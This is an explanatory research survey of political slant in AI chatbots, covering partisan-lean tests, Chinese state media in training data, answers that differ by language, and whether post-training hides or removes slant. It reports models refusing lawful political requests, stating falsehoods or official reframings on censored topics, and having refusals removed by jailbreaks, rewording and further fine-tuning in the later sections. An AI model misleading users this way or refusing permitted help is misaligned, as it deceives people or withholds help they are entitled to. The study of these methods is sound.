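In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six leading models political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave arguments from both sides in the other 93%.

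Two of the models suggest that changing a model's answers on one topic is much easier than changing its overall slant. The social media platform Gab says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok also leaned left overall, but on transgender rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone had intervened on that topic.

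However, the Post's figures depend heavily on its instructions to the models. It limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second side. One critic reran the test on two of the models, got similar results with the original instructions, and then removed the restrictions step by step. The last step also dropped questions where the Post assigned a party a view that few people in that party hold, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

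| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions on style or length | 34% | 9% |
| No fringe questions either | 16% | 0% |

When the critic had other models judge which side each of the remaining answers favoured, they still found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers, compared with 30% of Claude's. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to present the right's arguments properly. The Post's measure exaggerated one-sidedness, but it could also miss a slant, because an answer can mention both sides and still recommend one.

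Developers have tried to reduce the slant in training and through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards replies for matching written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This preference optimisation has an explicit political target, which the datasets in Bhatia and colleagues' study mostly lacked.

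Anthropic tests the result with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model does well if it helps equally thoroughly with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Only Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, so the comparison is not entirely even. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, though GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time.

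Scores for later Claude models have stayed high. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran its own smaller test, in which two of the models each treated both sides alike in at least 34 of 36 prompt pairs.

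OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures five faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that the model presents as its own. On about 500 questions, the GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotionally charged questions from a liberal viewpoint produced the most bias. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

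Harrison describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, users found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. Such a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any slant it hides is masked rather than overridden.

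### Balanced answers and forced choices

A model with a strong political preference can still help both sides even-handedly. If it imitates conservatives and liberals equally well, it will get full marks on Anthropic's test, regardless of which position it would choose itself.

Two studies of the 2026 US midterm elections suggest that chatbots can strongly favour one party when told to pick a candidate, yet rarely recommend one when they are not. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the research studio Convovo, which told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 people put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts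 without forcing a choice. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers shifted towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

Grok's result is further evidence that commercial chatbots don't inevitably lean left. A year and a half earlier, users in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study had rated the models from Grok's developer as the second most left-leaning. Brookings likewise found, in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change much as politics in Washington shifted. Post-training may not fully explain Grok's Convovo result, because the chatbot searched the web during the test and often retrieved conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers.

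The political centre also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on roughly 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed from them on migration, crime and gender. A model can be centrist in Sweden but on the left in the United States, where single-payer health care, which GPT-5.5 backed in the Post's test, is a partisan position.

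The contrast between GPT's forced choices and ChatGPT's ordinary answers looks like masking. An instruction to name one candidate favours neither party, so it should not create a 97% preference for Democrats in a model that has none. But the two tests used different set-ups. Convovo accessed the model through a developer interface, and OpenAI says the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions. The forced choices also do not show where the preference came from. It could have come from pretraining, or SFT could have created it before later training taught the model not to state it.

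## Slant that depends on the language of the question

Chatbots can also show a different slant when asked the same question in another language. If post-training only hides a slant, and does so mainly in English, the slant should return when people ask in Chinese or Turkish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its six studies trace how government control of the media can affect chatbots through their training text. Five concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

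### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus built from web pages, for wording that matched two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

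The measure scores the similarity of two documents from 0 to 1 by comparing their five-word sequences. A score of 0.2 or above counts as a match. If two documents each contain 100 distinct sequences, they reach the threshold if they share 20. Two research assistants checked a sample, and each judged that at least 85.6% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

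Counting by website gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another web corpus. The results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the corpora and lists of sites differ.

Waight and colleagues also tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorised text. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models produced something close to the remaining ten words for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The state-media phrases had more possible endings in ordinary web text than the common phrases did, so the result is not explained by their endings being easy to guess. Memorisation shows that the models saw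 the text during training, but not that the text changed their answers.

### Adding state media to a small model

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted Chinese news and another on unscripted Chinese news from state-controlled papers, matched by topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages that did not closely match any state-coordinated media.

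Every copy then went through the same SFT on 6,706 examples, nearly all in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model given the same SFT but no extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, the two models should give the more favourable answer equally often.

After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government in almost 80% of the comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model and the copy trained on general web pages answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country.

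English answers also became more favourable, but by less. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

The experiment shows that a slant from pretraining text can survive some post-training. But this post-training was mild. It taught the model to follow instructions, without preference optimisation or any attempt to change its answers about China. The model was also trained on the state media text just before SFT, when new text tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues tested the copies only after SFT, so they cannot say how much of the effect SFT removed.

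The figure of almost 80% also doesn't measure how large the change was. It counts how often one answer was more favourable than the other, so a small but consistent difference could produce it. In a separate test, where GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, scripted news did raise the share of favourable answers most.

### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

Waight and colleagues then compared commercial chatbots' answers in Chinese and English. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both languages, and the researchers translated the answers to hide their original language from nine raters. On average, 75.3% of the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance, so Chinese prompts do not make GPT-3.5 more positive about everything.

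A larger test used language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider in each company's more capable model. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o judged both their own answers and those of their companies' other models, but correcting the results with human ratings barely changed them. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, though not to the United Kingdom or the United States.

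The same pattern appeared with questions from real users. WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, supplied 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party, and two Chinese question-and-answer sites supplied 130. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. Slant in the answers can therefore end up in documents that other people read.

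The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation, language and cross-national results on the newest models available when the paper came out. Readers can explore the comparisons on the project website.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues' independent study, *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025, later updated), put statements on seven disputed topics to 11 chat models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in Faulborn and colleagues' test, each statement also appeared in a reversed version. For example, the models received both the claim that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it and the opposite claim.

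On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), all 11 models moved towards China when the language of the questions changed from English to Mandarin. The shifts ranged from 0.49 to 1.32 points and averaged 0.84. Switching from English to Portuguese moved the models towards China by only 0.12 points on average, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

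### State control or ordinary differences between languages

Chinese text could favour China without help from the state, because people may write more warmly about their own country. The Llama experiment gives some support to this explanation, since even general web pages made the model more favourable. But the state influences those pages too, because censors remove criticism from Chinese websites, and what is left may look like ordinary opinion. Scripted news had a larger effect than matched unscripted news, which is better evidence that the government's own wording matters, although the matching used broad topics and may have missed differences in what the articles covered.

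In the sixth study, a broader test, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models, in both the national language and English, about each country's leaders, institutions and political system. Where the press was less free, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than those in English. Where it was most free, the answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

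The freest countries did not show the effect, which is evidence against the explanation that people everywhere simply praise their own country in their own language. The effect also largely disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken. It held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when Chinese replaced English.

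This is still a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two categories with the least press freedom. Those countries may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much text their citizens publish online. Li and colleagues report that state media supplied 8.3% of the web pages in Turkmen and 7.7% of those in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but the state media pages in Nynorsk all came from editorially independent broadcasters. If state control explains the pattern, who decides what state media publish matters as well as how much they publish.

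English is not a neutral baseline either. The English corpus that Li and colleagues examined contains 2.35 million pages from Chinese state outlets. If such pages also make English answers more favourable to China, the gap between answers in the two languages understates the total influence of state media.

Chatbots that search the web can acquire a slant without any training on state media. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to draw on, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. A chatbot that retrieves Chinese pages for Chinese questions could therefore answer differently in Chinese than in other languages, even if its training had not made it favour either side.

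### What a language gap shows about post-training

Suppose a chat model scores 0 (neutral) towards China's government in English and 1 (favourable) in Chinese. Each row of this table describes a different way exactly those scores could arise.

| What happened | Base model, English | Base model, Chinese | Effect of post-training, English | Effect of post-training, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining created the gap, and post-training changed neither language | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
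| Pretraining created the gap, and post-training moved both languages equally | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The base model was equally slanted in both languages, and post-training changed only English | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Post-training created the gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If post-training did not change a model's Chinese answers, a political slant in those answers was never masked. The slant in Chinese also would not show that the same slant is merely masked in English, because post-training could have removed it there. To establish masking, researchers would have to make the slant reappear in the model's English answers.

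The distinction also affects the remedy. If post-training failed to carry over to Chinese, a developer could correct this by adding Chinese examples. But if post-training masked the slant in Chinese as well, more examples of the same kind might only hide the slant more thoroughly.

One result from the Llama experiment suggests that English post-training leaves Chinese answers partly untouched. When Waight and colleagues translated the SFT examples into Chinese, all three kinds of added text had a weaker effect on the model's answers. The content of the examples was the same, so the language must have made the difference. But the researchers measured the effect against a comparison model that had also received the Chinese SFT. If the translated examples made that model more favourable to China, the gap between the two models would shrink even if the extra pretraining had as much influence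 as before.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025), however, found no significant difference in chat models' overall left-right stances between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian. The study tested 15 models on the same 239 statements from voting advice applications that Ceron and colleagues used to study OLMo, but only six models answered consistently enough for a comparison. The models were more supportive of environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

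Weeber and colleagues then used DPO to steer two of the models, Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to the left or the right. The training examples were statements from party manifestos, all in English, with agreement or disagreement as the preferred answer. Stances still moved in all five languages, and they moved further under steering to the right because the models already leaned left. Afterwards, Phi showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed one only on the welfare state, after steering to the right.

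Weeber and colleagues did not test whether English post-training carries over to Chinese as well as it does to German. If it does, the gap is unlikely to come from post-training failing to reach Chinese. They caution, however, that languages from different political and cultural settings may behave differently. The Llama experiment gives a reason for that caution, since the effect of Chinese state media spread most to languages that share tokens with Chinese. On the other hand, Weeber and colleagues cite a study by Neplenbroek and colleagues in which English DPO against social bias also worked in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones.

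Post-training can transfer strongly across languages and still leave a gap between them, because shifting a model's political stance by the same amount in every language preserves the original differences. This could help reconcile Weeber and colleagues' steering result with *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which finds that models take different political stances when given the same prompt in different languages.

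Guey and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers were on average 0.87 points more favourable to China than those from US developers. The developer's home country explained 9.1% of the variation in answers, the language of the question 8.8%, and the interaction between them only 0.5%. Switching between English and Mandarin therefore shifted answers by a similar amount whichever country the developer came from. The study did not include base models, so the difference between developers may come from post-training or from their choice of pretraining data.

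The best evidence that the gap begins before post-training comes from *It's the humans, not the data*, in which all seven base models moved towards China when the prompts changed from English to Chinese. If each model were equally likely to move either way, all seven would move in the same direction about 1.6% of the time. Excluding the Mistral and GLM base models, whose scores are unreliable for other reasons, leaves five models, which would all move in the same direction about 6% of the time. The Chinese prompts also imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style may itself have made official views more likely.

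Together, these results make it likely that pretraining created much of the gap on China and that post-training did not remove it. They do not show that post-training hid a slant that still exists in English.

### A Taiwan test with the opposite pattern

If pretraining text alone explained the slant, models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports an apparent exception. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country, in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided a list of phrases linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

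| Model | Answers that passed in Chinese | Answers that passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

DeepSeek Chat came closer to Beijing's position in English than in Chinese. Ko suggests that its developer may have deliberately trained it to promote that position to foreign readers, but calls this explanation speculative. The same pattern could arise without that intention if post-training taught the model the position mainly through English examples.

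A simpler explanation is that Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China. If a model imitates the kind of writer the prompt suggests, these questions would have led it to draw more on Taiwanese writers. Ko lists the lack of a test in simplified characters as a limitation.

The difference between the two languages is also uncertain. DeepSeek Chat is the only model with a significant result in Ko's test (p = 0.046), but only four of its questions had different outcomes, and the test is only approximate for so few cases. An exact calculation gives p = 0.125. An answer also fails under Ko's criteria if it describes both sides' claims without acknowledging Taiwan's sovereignty, so a low score can reflect caution as well as support for Beijing.

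Other results make DeepSeek Chat look like an exception among Chinese models. MiniMax M2, also from a Chinese developer, passed one more question in English than in Chinese. In Guey and colleagues' larger test, which included questions about Taiwan, a later DeepSeek model leaned more towards China in Mandarin, as did every other model. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse in Chinese in Ko's test, in line with Waight and colleagues' results. GPT-5.2's perfect scores show that a model can answer these questions consistently in both languages, but not how OpenAI achieved this.

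### How Qwen's base model can still be neutral

Qwen 2.5 7B's base model scored neutral on China, which is surprising if Chinese state media influence models through pretraining, because a Chinese developer's pretraining text presumably includes plenty of Chinese news. Prompts in Chinese raised the score by only 0.13 log-odds, which left it almost exactly neutral.

The difference in subject matter explains part of this. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system, the subjects on which state wording is most common in the training data. Bladon and Bent asked about made-up disputes between countries, none of them over Taiwan or Xinjiang. A model trained on thousands of articles praising the National People's Congress learns how Chinese newspapers describe it, but those articles contain much less about who is to blame when an unnamed aircraft crosses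 a border.

The answer format matters too. A Chinese-language question about the Communist Party encourages a model to use the phrasing of official texts, which a free answer allows but a forced choice between A and B mostly prevents. If Qwen's neutral score comes from an even mixture of speakers, such a question could still shift the mixture toward supporters of China's government.

The Llama experiment also doesn't show that every model trained on Chinese news will have a strong slant. It added state media at the end of training to a model trained on little Chinese text, so the rest of the training data did little to dilute the new articles. A model trained on far more Chinese text from many sources should change less with each additional article.

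Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. Pretraining could make Qwen more favourable to China's institutions when it answers in Chinese, while Alibaba's post-training gives it a preference for China in disputes with other countries, in English as well. A comparison between developers suggests that the effect of post-training can be at least as strong as that of pretraining. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts in both languages. This difference was more consistent than the one between Chinese and English answers in any of the four commercial models they audited. DeepSeek's pretraining data may account for some of the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

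Neither study tested this combined explanation directly. Asking Qwen's base model Waight and colleagues' questions about leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, with a few neutral worked examples in the prompt, would show whether a gap between the two languages existed before Alibaba's post-training.

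## What returns under jailbreaks and further fine-tuning

A slant in a model's Chinese answers does not show that the same slant is hidden in its English ones. A more direct test is to jailbreak the chat model or fine-tune it further, then check which behaviors return in the same language. Both methods can undo refusals that a developer trained into a model, but a refusal can hide several different things, most of which are not political stances.

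### Knowledge, stances and roles

A jailbreak gives direct evidence of a masked slant only if it reveals a stance that the base model also had. For example, a chat model might decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and then answer after a jailbreak. If it only describes the protests and the army's crackdown, it has revealed knowledge that it had withheld. If it condemns or defends the crackdown, and judges other acts of China's government the same way however the questions are worded, it has shown a stance. But if the jailbreak told it to write as a dissident or a party official, the judgement came from that role.

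In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on topics censored in China, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they knew the facts. To measure how much the models knew, the researchers listed more than 1,500 facts and pooled ten answers to each question. They counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

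The smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts in ordinary use, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The researchers had picked the questions that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, so the 26% is not typical of the smaller model's answers about China.

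Fine-tuning on the general-purpose Alpaca examples also made the answers more truthful. But when the researchers kept Alpaca's questions and replaced the replies with ones written by a DeepSeek model, the answers became less truthful. The kind of reply in the new examples evidently matters, so the idea that any further training wears away the censorship cannot fully explain the result. No method removed all the false statements.

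Some of the most effective prompts in the study gave the model an unbiased speaker to imitate. They also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The facts these prompts elicited are good evidence of retained knowledge, whoever the model was imitating. Any criticism of China's government in the same answers is much weaker evidence of the model's own stance, because the prompt supplied the speaker. The researchers also did not test whether the base models were critical of the government. A base model trained on both state and foreign newspapers can reproduce both versions of an event without favouring either.

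### The case for shallow change

The expectation that the effects of pretraining will return owes much to two papers from 2023 and 2024, which used models that are small by current standards. The later one, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because a token to which it assigns probability p takes only about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model of limited size that has to compress two bodies of text saves the most space by prioritizing the larger one.

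Ji and colleagues use this idea to work out what happens when a developer adds a small amount of new training data:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the post-training data, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each of them. l is the amount of new data relative to the post-training data, and Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. If a model had 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 200 million of post-training, k would be 10,000, and new data would damage what the model learned in post-training on the order of 10,000 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

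The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once. In practice post-training comes last, and the text a model sees last tends to influence it most, so the real imbalance is probably smaller. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether a model moves back towards its starting point more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on example conversations and saved each at three stages. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and vice versa. Going back produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to 0.096. Part of the gap may exist only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

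The second experiment trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The more positive reviews or safe answers a model had been trained on, the faster its positivity or safety score fell at first, before levelling off. This initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so even a model that had lost it completely could learn it again. To show that the old behaviour had survived, the experiment would have needed a comparison model that never had it.

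Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) included such a control in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. In one test, they trained a small model to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b. The fine-tuning strings always contained one more b than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one. When fine-tuning had changed the parameters in small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original count.

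Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that write children's stories. Six versions learned to write plot twists in pretraining and were then fine-tuned not to. A control model saw no twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained all of the models to write twists and measured how many of their stories had one.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
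|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Two versions that started level with the control | 12%, 12% | 56%, 44% | 69%, 81% | 75%, 81% |
| The other four versions | 31–69% | 81–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |

Before retraining, two of the versions wrote no more twists than a model that had never learned to write them, so a test of ordinary behaviour would have suggested that fine-tuning had erased the ability. Their faster recovery shows that some of it remained. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. The pattern across all six versions is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

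The depth of the change also depended on the training method. In another letter-counting model, larger training steps altered the original computation when the data contained no shortcut. Fine-tuning often uses steps 10 to 1,000 times smaller than pretraining does, which favours shallow change. But the heavy post-training that leading developers now use may change models more deeply than any of the training in these experiments.

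Both papers also concern abilities and habits that the pretrained model clearly had. If a base model holds an even mixture of left-wing and right-wing speakers, the compression argument predicts only that a left-leaning chat version would drift back to that mixture, which would suggest amplification rather than masking.

### Safety training that outlasts later training

Studies from 2023 onwards repeatedly found that further fine-tuning weakens refusals. According to a review in Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, small sets of harmful examples removed much of the safety training from open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Harmless examples could also weaken it, but not as much. Plaut expected the same in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, but found that most of the safety training lasted.

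The experiments used 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks for it, whereas an unsafe one may guess. Four open models scored poorly on safety to begin with, although their developers had already given them safety training. Plaut used DPO to make them safer and then to make them more helpful. The share of the safety gain that survived was

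persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34 would give a persistence of 0.84. That was also the average in the experiments, with individual results between 0.64 and 1.05. In the opposite order, safety training wiped out nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

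In Plaut's study, the agents' caution mostly survived later helpfulness training, even though that training rewarded completing tasks, which often meant acting rashly. This is evidence against a general rule that new training quickly removes whatever post-training added. Plaut suggests that cautious behaviour may already have been close to the best available strategy for helpfulness, so further training changed it little. The helpfulness training may also have been ineffective. The study covers one set of tasks and one training method, and Plaut presents it as adding to the work on chatbots rather than contradicting it.

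A trained behavior can also persist without having overridden the old one. An agent that stays cautious after one kind of further training can still become reckless after another, or under a jailbreak. Plaut's result makes it less likely that an old habit will return by accident, but it cannot show that the habit is gone.

### Refusals that came back in DeepSeek R1

Political censorship in Chinese models is closer to the question of slant, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is the best-documented case. Many of its refusals seem to have come from post-training. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. DeepSeek's version refused questions about Taiwan, human rights in China and other sensitive subjects that Llama answered. Meta had pretrained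 both models, so the refusals must have come from the later training, whether or not DeepSeek intended them in this version.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. This exaggerates the contrast, since the prompts were chosen because R1 censors them and leave out any that only V3 refused. Still, a gap this large would be hard to explain by the models' shared pretraining text.

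The AI search company Perplexity then tried to remove the censorship with more training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them and paired each with a factual answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the description published with the retrained model, reports a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and no loss of mathematical or reasoning ability. Because the training supplied the answers, it taught the model what to say as well as letting it say what it already knew. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty examples left out the censored topics, so they give clearer evidence of retained knowledge.

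Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 refused none of the sensitive topics they tested when its parameters were stored at full precision. An 8-bit version, which rounds the parameters to save memory, refused ten groups of those topics. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit version to customers, a problem it had fixed by April 2025.

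The refusals returned in the 8-bit model although nobody had trained it to refuse again, and rounding does not favour either side of a political dispute. Perplexity's training had therefore masked the refusals rather than overridden them. One plausible reason is that the training changed many parameters only slightly, and rounding erased some of those changes. This is the clearest case of masking in the work on Chinese models, and it shows that one round of post-training can hide the effects of another. Because the refusals themselves came from post-training, it does not show that post-training hides a slant acquired in pretraining.

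R1 also expresses political stances. Ollama, a service for running open models, repeats an example from Perplexity in which R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and did not address the share price. If a retrained model answers the question, it has stopped inserting that position, but its answer does not show that a contrary view had been hidden in the model.

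*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned, and rejects the simpler views that it is a thin mask over a neutral core or that it is fixed in the model. DeepSeek's official app adds filters that can interrupt or replace an answer, so researchers who test only the app cannot tell how much of the censorship is in the model itself.

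### Which political requests models refuse

A refusal can be political without expressing an opinion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities. The versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The same activity might take place in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, or in invented towns. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the request concerned China.

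The models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship of social media, which found that censors target collective action more than criticism. The refusals are therefore a poor measure of support for the government, since a model that refuses to help organise a pro-Beijing rally has a political boundary but not an obviously pro-Beijing stance.

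In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used 144 other requests, all about authoritarian politics. They automatically reworded the ones that a model refused and checked whether it would then comply. The models that initially refused most often were not the hardest to jailbreak. These results are preliminary, and successful rewording restores only the model's assistance, which does not necessarily reflect agreement with a request's political aims.

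The study cannot identify which stage of training produced the refusals, since the models differ in their pretraining data as well as their post-training. Overall, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.243). The evidence from matched requests is stronger because it compares each model with itself.

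### From refusal to reframing

A model that stops refusing may answer with facts or with the government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured the two separately. They gave nine models that can interpret images politically sensitive photographs and questions, and collected 21,708 responses. They counted a response as state-aligned if it advanced the official account, for instance by describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

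| Qwen generation | Refusals | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

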